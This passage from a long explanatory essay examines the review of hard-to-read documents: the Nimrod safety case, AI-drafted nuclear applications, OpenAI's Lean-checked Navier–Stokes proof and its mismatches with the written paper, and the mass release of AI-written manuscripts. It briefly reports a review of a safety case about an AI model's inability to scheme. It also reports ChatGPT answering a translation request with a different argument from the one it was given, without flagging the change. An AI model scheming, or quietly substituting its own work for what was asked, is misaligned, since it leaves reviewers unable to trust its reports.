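Haddon-Cave saw the Nimrod lapse as part of a wider military culture of "paper safety", in which consultants wrote long documents, sometimes to justify their invoices, and sent them to units that never used them. The documents gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, the consultants often worked from the original design papers and so ignored wear. Some had never visited the type of aircraft they were writing about. That last criticism was of military safety cases in general, but none of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed.

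Auditors did not correct this, because they tended to examine the process rather than the argument. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He said that audits followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod project had held its meetings and collected its signatures without checking whether its safety case was adequate.

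A well-drawn safety argument can make problems harder to see. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, warned about diagrams in which engineers claim to have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then refer the reader to a separate hazard log. The log may show that the hazards were resolved much less neatly. Kelly also observed that a safety case needs one person skilled at writing it and another skilled at attacking its assumptions, and that projects often lack the second.

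Deciding how much detail to include is harder than Haddon-Cave's call for brevity suggests. *DesCert* argues that a safety case which covered every source of failure in its full complexity would convince nobody, because no evaluator would have the resources to find all the flaws in it. For the Nimrod, the many pages drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and a source of ignition should never meet outside an engine's combustion chamber. A reviewer could have checked each compartment for whether fuel could get in and whether anything there was hot enough to light it. In the No. 7 bay, the answer to both was yes. But a very short document could leave out the bay altogether, and its readers would be less likely to notice.

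Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger rather than by assuming safety. He also wanted the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. It is uncertain how much such changes improve safety. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a paper on applying the method to data-driven technology, points out that industries develop safety cases in such different ways that researchers can hardly tell which features make a difference. The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that a neglected safety case can give false comfort, but one accident cannot establish how well the recommended kind works.

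Reviewers who do read a safety case can find a good deal wrong with it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found important gaps in the argument when they judged it by the rigour needed for a decision to deploy the model. They attributed the gaps to the field's immaturity rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. They also worried that published criticism might discourage other companies from sharing their safety cases.

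### Reactor applications drafted with AI

Nuclear regulators depend heavily on documents like these. In Britain, a condition of every nuclear site licence requires safety cases for each stage from design to decommissioning, according to guidance from the nuclear regulator, ONR. A single chapter can run to 165 pages, as does Rolls-Royce SMR's *Environment, Safety, Security and Safeguards Case Version 2, Tier 1, Chapter 15* (2024), which the company does not present as AI-written. Some of the modelling in that chapter reflects an earlier stage of the design than the rest, according to its record of changes. A reviewer needs to know that and would have trouble working it out from the text alone.

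In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use a Microsoft system to draft the engineering and safety reports that developers submit for construction permits and operating licences. The AI assembles text from existing analyses and data but does not perform the safety analysis. Engineers are supposed to check and correct the draft before it goes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

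The Commission's experts then have to review the application against a deadline. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump directed the Commission to set an 18-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The limit restricts how long the regulator has to find what the applicant's engineers missed, but not how long those engineers have to check the draft. Faster drafting could also bring in more applications for the same number of experts to read.

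Supporters of such tools expect more consistent documents and less clerical work. Haddon-Cave's evidence gives some support to this view. He found that drawing up military safety cases had often become a "secretarial exercise", and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. If software can copy a pipe's dimensions correctly into forty tables, engineers may have more time to check whether the pipe is in the right place.

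The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects that licensing is a process of working out whether a plant is safe, and that the documents only record that process. Engineers may discover that they can't explain something when they try to write the explanation themselves, but miss this when they correct a fluent draft. A small error in the draft could also be hard to spot. The objection concerns a risk, not a reported accident or failed application, but the Nimrod case makes it hard to dismiss. Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod project team, which did not use AI, had "outsourced its thinking".

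Much therefore depends on which sentences the AI writes. Copying a measured temperature from a test report is clerical, and a second program can check the copy against the original. Stating that the temperature leaves an adequate margin is a judgement. A consistent style can also hide a problem. If chapters were based on two different stages of a design, and a drafting tool rewrote them in one style and dropped the note explaining the difference, the document would be more dangerous even though it was easier to read.

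### What a reader can check at a desk

The Nimrod's safety case was so poor that a careful reader could have rejected it just by reading it. Correcting it would have taken more than reading, and each of these questions about the dry bay needs a different source of evidence.

| Question about the Nimrod | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Has anyone left hazards open or unclassified? | The hazard list |
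| Does the "Tolerable" rating have evidence behind it? | The hazard assessment and the reports it cites |
| How close are the fuel couplings to the hot duct? | The aircraft, with the bay open |
| Where does fuel go if a tank overflows during refuelling? | A test of the refuelling system |
| How often do couplings leak, and what do crews do about it? | Repair records, and the people at the base |

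The method for the third question is *zonal hazard analysis*, which examines the dangers that come from where parts sit in relation to one another, as the Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, explains. It suits cases like the Nimrod, where separate drawings may show a sound fuel system and a sound air duct, but the two are dangerous because they share a compartment. Comparing accurate drawings can reveal some of these dangers, but an engineer has to inspect the aircraft itself when mechanics have modified and repaired it for decades.

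Inspecting the bay would not have revealed every hazard. An engineer who opened it would have seen the couplings, the duct and the low point where fuel could collect, but perhaps no fuel. Someone had to test the system or reason carefully about the valves to learn that fuel could get there during refuelling. The mechanics at Kinloss were best placed to say how often the couplings leaked. Sir Clive Loader, the air force's commander-in-chief at the time of the inquiry, said that any review of the safety case must involve air and ground crews, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

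Reviewers can't inspect a reactor that hasn't been built, or question the mechanics who maintain it. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a reactor design proposed for Britain, the assessor for internal hazards examined the claims, arguments and evidence for a generic plant, and made the judgement subject to a later assessment of the actual site. That is a sensible limit on an approval based on documents. An AI-drafted application can be reviewed in the same way, provided engineers compare the finished pipes, valves and cables with the text before anyone loads the fuel.

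## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

A program can check far more of a mathematical proof than of a safety case, because a safety case also has to match a physical system such as an aircraft or a reactor. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page AI-written proof about the motion of fluids, along with a version in Lean, a proof assistant, that had passed Lean's check. Within two weeks mathematicians broadly believed the result, though few could follow the text. Three researchers then showed that the text and the Lean version use different arguments in places, so the check covers less of the 166 pages than a reader might assume.

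### Whether a fluid can reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid, which they treat as a continuous substance rather than as separate molecules. Engineers use them for aircraft, and forecasters use them for weather. The open question was whether motion that starts smoothly, without jumps or kinks, can later break down. In this breakdown, called a *singularity*, the speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would no longer describe the fluid.

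A much simpler equation shows how a quantity can become infinite so soon. Suppose a speed v starts at 1 and always increases at a rate equal to its own square. At time t it is

v = 1/(1 − t)

which gives 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and no value at all at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity (internal friction) works against such growth. For about 90 years nobody could show whether it always prevents a breakdown.

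In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem description would settle it. Under statements A and B, smooth motion always continues, while under C and D it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of both C and D.

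In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. The hard part was keeping the force smooth, since an infinite force could easily produce an infinite speed. Several terms in the equations become enormous near the core, and they have to cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

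### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. It used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it was then releasing to the public. The model ran as many *agents*, copies that work on their own, run code and send each other messages. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth motion continues and others to prove that it breaks down.

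Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of adopting the method that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using, after it learned of their progress, and that OpenAI denied this.

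Nobody could review the work by reading the message logs. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, and reading one every ten seconds, day and night, would take about ten months.

People could not have written the Lean version in 17 hours either. Formalising the Kepler proof took a large team more than eleven years.

### A proof that few people could read

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans", but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. He also complained that it does not show which parts are important and which are routine. This makes the paper harder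 to learn from and also harder to review, because a referee with limited time needs to know which pages to read most closely.

Buckmaster called the paper "terribly written". He was in dispute with OpenAI, but he also criticized his own related papers, which he said he had rushed out because of OpenAI's announcement. Lean may make this kind of haste more common. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, observes that mathematicians now use a Lean proof as a time stamp, which lets them claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow.

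The mathematicians NPR spoke to believed the result because the Lean code had compiled, meaning Lean processed all of it without an error. Gómez-Serrano said there seemed to be a consensus on that basis. They said openly that their confidence came from Lean and did not claim to have worked through the written proof, so this was not nominal review. But "the proof is correct" can mean that the theorem is true or that the written argument is sound, and Lean had given them good evidence only for the first.

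Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. He told NPR that the aim had never been only to solve this one problem, and that the understanding behind the answer was what mattered. OpenAI later set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help it review and publish new results. Martin Hairer, who had also signed the statement, joined the group.

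### What a successful Lean check certifies

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. The statement might be "for every real number x ≥ −1, x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0". Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and its core program, the *kernel*, checks each one. If a step fails, the file does not compile.

A Lean file can compile without a real proof in two ways. Its author can write "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step, or add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. Someone who added "a fluid can break down" as an axiom could then prove the theorem in one line. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) therefore describes success as code that compiles with no "sorry" and no extra axioms. If the code meets those conditions and the kernel works properly, the formal statement follows from Lean's standard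 axioms, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

Howlett wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness, which is fair if it refers to the formal statement. One possible exception is a bug in Lean. In the comments on the Computational Complexity post, a reader who had asked better-informed people reported that such bugs seem to appear only in examples built to exploit them. Another reader thought an unchecked swarm of AI agents might find one. That worry is reasonable for a system that searches for anything Lean will accept, and a second checker written by different people would reduce the risk.

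The first reader thought an error in the Lean statement itself was more likely. A person has to confirm that the Lean definitions of a fluid's motion, a smooth force and finite energy match those in the official Navier–Stokes problem. A small mistake could make the problem easy. For example, if the formal statement did not require the force to be smooth, an author could cause the breakdown with an infinite force.

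Experienced Lean users take this risk seriously. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan commented on an earlier formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem that someone was using for a different claim (Lean community, *Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated, asked whether experts had double-checked it, and said he thought it was wrong. The reader who commented in September wrote that someone had "presumably" checked OpenAI's statement carefully by then. That is likely for such a famous problem, but a check can be missed because people assume it has already been done.

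The Clay Institute decides whether the result qualifies for the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the official terms, and suggested that OpenAI chose not to claim the prize because it doubted this too. The concern about the force looks misplaced, because statements C and D allow a smooth one. OpenAI's motive is unclear, since the company said only that it released the result to report its models' progress. The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reported that the Poincaré conjecture was still the only Millennium problem officially listed as solved after the announcement.

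### A wrong proof with a valid translation

Bastounis and colleagues were interested in whether the Lean check shows anything about the written text. They started with the cubic

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the theorem that p(x) is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they wrote a faulty proof of it. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, however, p(x) is 1 and this product is −1. The remark about the factors is wrong as well, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is

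p(x) = x²(x − 1) − (x − 1) = (x² − 1)(x − 1) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows.

They gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write that argument as Lean code that compiles. This was impossible, because no code that relies on the false factorisation can compile. ChatGPT instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only the faulty proof and the successful check could easily have approved the faulty proof despite its two mistakes.

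This can happen even when the written proof is correct. In another test, the researchers gave ChatGPT a correct proof about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that mirror themselves across the diagonal. The theorem says that if you multiply such a table by itself, the diagonal entries of the result add up to at least 0. The written proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal becomes 0, then adds the squares of the remaining entries. The Lean proof adds the squares of all the original entries without changing coordinates. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written method gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the Lean method gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

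This happens because AI systems usually produce these translations by drafting a Lean proof and revising it until it compiles. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the formal statement, so a draft can compile even if it doesn't follow the written argument. If the written argument depends on a false step, a draft has to depart from it to compile.

### Where the text and the code differ

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. Their first example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about recovering a function from its rate of change, F, in one slanted direction. The lemma limits how rough the recovered function can be. To control its derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) up to order m, one has to control somewhat more derivatives of F. The two versions are

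Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here N⁻¹F is the recovered function. The double bars with a subscript m stand for the largest value of a function or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that depend on m. The paper needs four extra derivatives of F, while the code needs five.

Both proofs write F as a sum of infinitely many waves and must show that the corresponding sum for the recovered function is finite. Each bounded derivative of F makes the high-frequency waves shrink faster by one power of the frequency. Each derivative of the recovered function cancels one of those powers, and recovering the function cancels one more because it requires dividing by numbers that may be very small.

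| Powers of the frequency | Paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the derivatives of F | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Used by the derivatives of the recovered function | m | m |
| Used by the small divisors | 1 | 1 |
| Left over | 3 | 4 |
| Needed for a finite sum | more than 2 | more than 2 |

Four derivatives are therefore enough, as the paper claims, provided that its earlier bound on the small divisors holds. The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F. This does not affect the theorem, which the Lean proof reaches using five derivatives. But the researchers found the same fifth derivative in related parts of the code, and none of the Lean results they cite establishes the paper's sharper estimate. A mathematician who used that estimate elsewhere could not rely on those results to support it.

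The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure, numbered (10.19) in the paper. It helps prove that any two solutions of the constructed problem have the same velocity. The proof needs this because statement C says that no smooth solution exists, and showing that one solution breaks down would not rule out another. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a published theorem at this step, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact. The AI may have found that easier, because every theorem used in Lean needs a formal proof.

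For this comparison, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma or bound worried them and asked it to point out discrepancies. It answered in just over three minutes each time. Checking the text and the code by hand was delicate and very time-consuming. The researchers suspect more mismatches exist.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they state in a disclaimer that they do not claim OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because the Lean check does not establish that the proof's intermediate steps are right.

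OpenAI described its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. That could mean only the main theorems, in which case the code does what the company promised. But readers had reason to expect more, because The Next Web called the code "a formalisation of the argument" and NPR said that mathematicians use Lean to check whether proofs are correct.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, which followed a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October, OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. That would explain the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code without an error in either. It would also mean that no machine had checked the paper's argument, which mathematicians were still trying to follow. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thought the Lean code did reflect a solution to the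 Navier–Stokes problem, which is useful support from a critic. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said at the meeting that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

One remedy would be to write a new paper from the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check the translation from Lean into prose.

### How far the translation theorem reaches

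The same paper contains a theorem that sounds more discouraging. The researchers informally describe faithful translation by AI as harder than any computational problem, including the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

Their argument concerns a textbook author who defines a number without checking that it exists. The author has a list of polynomial equations, each containing a natural number n and some unknowns. For one equation on the list, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

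(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

This is true of any number r, but r exists only if n does. The equation 2x − n = 0 has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, so n is 1, r is ½ and the remark makes sense. But the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no suitable n exists and r is undefined.

A Lean translation of that second case can still compile. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then gives r the value 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4. A faithful translator should have declined to translate the passage.

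According to the theorem, if the equations may have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide for every equation whether the required n exists. This is true even of a program that can look up the answer to any halting problem. The researchers also construct more complicated definitions that raise the difficulty step by step without limit, which is what they mean by "any computational problem".

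The theorem therefore rules out a translator that gives the right response to every text in an infinite family, either a faithful translation or a statement that none is possible. The researchers accept that it does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell". Nor does it prevent a person from checking a particular text, as with the two equations above, which took a line or two each. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem for all programs, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and then ends will stop.

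The researchers' example also has a workaround that their theorem does not rule out. A translator could add "such an n exists" to the Lean file as a separate claim that someone has to prove. This might not count as faithful in their strict sense, because the original text took n for granted. But it would show the reader the gap that a zero would hide.

The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 is much simpler. One document requires four extra derivatives and the other five, and a specialist can see the difference by comparing the two passages. The practical obstacle is finding enough reviewer time to compare so many passages. Bastounis and colleagues describe Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Meta mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

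Lean users soon objected. Meta reported in its paper that it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy wrote on the Lean forum that he could not find one of these formalisations without a fatal error. His post shows that a knowledgeable reader could catch errors the AI checkers had missed, although it was not a formal audit and concerned only one of the 26 books.

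How much people have to read depends on what they want to use the translation for. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished a few days before OpenAI's announcement, is 13 million lines long. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the statement and its definitions and let Lean check the proof. When a textbook is translated, somebody has to compare every statement with its translation, because later work may build on any of them.

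## 722 mathematical manuscripts released in one day

Mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier–Stokes paper when OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with results from the same unreleased model. Some were just as hard to read. Even clear manuscripts would have been hard to review in such numbers, because each needs a reader who knows its specific area of mathematics.

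### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent, according to a tally in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

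OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Most came from one prompt to one agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had taken about 10,000 agents. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 42 per cent of the main results had a complete Lean proof in the days after the release. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gives the number as 300 in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). The two figures agree if each manuscript counts as one main result, in which case about 420 manuscripts had no Lean proof. OpenAI promised to add more. But on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched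 the original problems.

OpenAI presented the manuscripts as "raw research data", not finished papers. It warned that the results were at different stages of verification, so some of those without a Lean proof might contain errors. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

### One wrong sign, three withdrawals

The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

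A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose one paper constructs a real number x with x² − 4 = 0, and two later papers begin with "let x be that number" and prove things about it. If the minus sign should have been a plus, the correct equation is x² + 4 = 0, which no real number satisfies. Both later papers are then about a number that doesn't exist. A referee could check every line of either one and find no mistake, because the mistake is in the first paper. A complete Lean proof of a later paper would have exposed the problem, since Lean would have required a proof that x exists.

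Relying on other unreviewed papers makes a result less certain even when nobody has found an error. A manuscript that relies on five others is sound only if all six are free of serious errors. If each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error of its own, and errors occur independently, the chance that all six are sound is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. It therefore makes sense to start by reviewing the manuscripts that others depend on.

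Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI found it in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a Bulgarian news report. Infobae, an Argentine news site, cites Scientific American as reporting that experts detected the error and OpenAI then withdrew the papers. Both reports are second-hand, and both could be partly right, since an outside reader might have noticed the sign and an audit might have traced its effects. In either case, the error was found after publication. The folder of one withdrawn manuscript, on a problem in algebraic geometry, is dated 18 September, so OpenAI apparently had more than two weeks to check it before publication.

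OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Retraction Watch lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. Lee describes the amendments as corrections of mistakes that invalidated results, which is too strong at least for the citation. Leech and colleagues regard repairs like these as normal in advanced mathematics, but a corrected statement still matters to anyone who has already used the old one.

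The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but this is not an error rate, because nobody had read most of the manuscripts closely by 7 October. Alex Townsend of Cornell University expects readers to find more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What the advisory group asked for

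OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) before the release. The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on the pace of its mathematical work, NPR reported.

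The group published its recommendations on 29 September, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that authors should understand their own argument, have verified it and take full responsibility for it. With AI, the person who wrote the prompt may be unable to do any of these. The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. It asked any that continued to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing cost, and not to use the results as marketing.

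OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the results and estimates of the computing cost, but did not name the model and supplied prompts for only ten of the proofs. AGMAI has not endorsed the findings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process in which people still need time to understand the work.

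### Objections and enthusiasm

Many of the complaints were about the writing in the manuscripts. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Neither man claimed to have found a mathematical error, but badly written papers take longer to check, and experts may decide not to check them at all.

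Lee also asks who should make sense of such papers. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts. Kevin Buzzard, the Lean specialist, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one formalised, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The share of manuscripts formalised may therefore be lower in some fields than the overall 42 per cent.

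Townsend would have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have cut the first release by more than half but left OpenAI holding hundreds of unpublished results, which mathematicians had already criticised in September. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release as a whole, calling the publication of more than 700 files at once a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

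Supporters focused more on what the model had achieved. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Much of this praise is compatible with the criticism, because a collection can contain important theorems and still communicate them poorly.

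### How many hours review would take

Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to check one unformalised manuscript and can spare four hours a week, or about 200 a year, for unpaid refereeing. Checking 420 manuscripts would take 16,800 hours, or all the refereeing time of 84 mathematicians for a year. The 40 hours is an assumption, so the table also gives a lower and a higher figure.

| Hours per manuscript | Total hours for 420 manuscripts | Mathematicians needed for one year |
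|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,400 | 42 |
| 40 | 16,800 | 84 |
| 100 | 42,000 | 210 |

These totals cover one referee per manuscript and no second reading after corrections. Readers would also need to compare the formal statement of each of the 300 formalised results with the original problem. If each comparison takes four hours, that adds 1,200 hours, which does not include checking the written proofs.

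Mathematics has far more than 84 researchers, so the total is not impossible, but the hours have to come from experts in each paper's specialism. An expert in fluid dynamics with time to spare adds nothing to the capacity for reviewing number theory. At four hours a week, Buzzard would need almost a year and a half to referee the seven number theory papers he thought relevant, and six years for all 30.

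OpenAI has offered to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand the results, but gave no dates. A meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard later that month recommended that universities change what they reward and recognise the work of adapting the profession to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the changes may temporarily add to the burden on academic staff. Credit would give specialists a reason to review, but they would not have any more time to do it.

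### What an unreviewed manuscript is worth

A reader who opens one of the 420 knows that a capable model produced the argument and that OpenAI selected it for release. How strongly that selection suggests the proof is correct depends partly on the problems the model failed to solve. If the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and produced convincing but wrong proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,700, and OpenAI's checks missed all the wrong proofs, the release would contain 300 right results and 74 wrong ones, so about a fifth would be wrong. If this happened for only 0.2 per cent of the 3,700, about seven results would be wrong, or some 2 per cent of the release.

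These rates are invented, and Lean proofs should make the real situation better than the first case. But the rates show why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. Mathematicians could use the failed attempts to study how often the model produces convincing wrong proofs, though a list of failures would not directly give that rate. They could also see which kinds of problem the model often fails to solve, and be more suspicious of claimed solutions to those.

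A manuscript can be useful before anyone reviews it. A specialist may find an idea in it worth pursuing, and a mathematician can prove a theorem that explicitly assumes its result, as many already do with the Riemann hypothesis. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, and some counterexamples are easy to test even if the text around them is unreadable. But a year without reported errors is little evidence that a manuscript is sound unless a competent reader has looked for them.

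### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

On 26 October, OpenAI announced its next big physics result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, but it gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists instead of releasing it to the public. Physicists use this theory to describe electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. To solve the Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must construct the theory rigorously, without approximations, and prove that it has a *mass gap*, which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the construction.

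The committee, led by David Gross, said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. AGMAI called for the details to be released immediately. The committee later defended the delay, saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. That would be a good reason if the claim had been private, but OpenAI had already announced it publicly, and outsiders could not test it.

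On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the code corresponded to the problem, but they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Like the Kepler referees, they were candid about what they had not checked, so their approval was real but limited.

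Critics then questioned the part they had checked. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University, quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a sequence approach a limit, but others may approach a different one. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., for example, the odd terms settle at 1 and the even terms at −1. The blogger argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. If so, even with faultless Lean code, the result would not solve half of the prize problem, although OpenAI had implied that it did. Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone", which does not settle whether it meets the terms.

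By 26 November the committee had also released the 1,147 pages, citing the controversy over its decision to hold them back. The text also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and a model that OpenAI had called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, describes the committee's assessments of these two parts as highly incomplete. It also objects that the unified model has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. The blogger is openly hostile to OpenAI and dismisses the whole text as "slop", but a physicist can check this objection without following the proof. If the objection is right, the theory does not match the known particles, even if the proof has no errors.

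## Code and experiments written by AI

Software teams merge new code every day, and AI now writes a large part of it, so review can't wait until somebody has time, as it can for a mathematics manuscript. The teams' systems automatically record who approved each change and what the reviewers wrote, so there is far more evidence about code review than about the refereeing of AI-written proofs. But the records do not show how many errors the reviewers missed.

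### What a code reviewer checks

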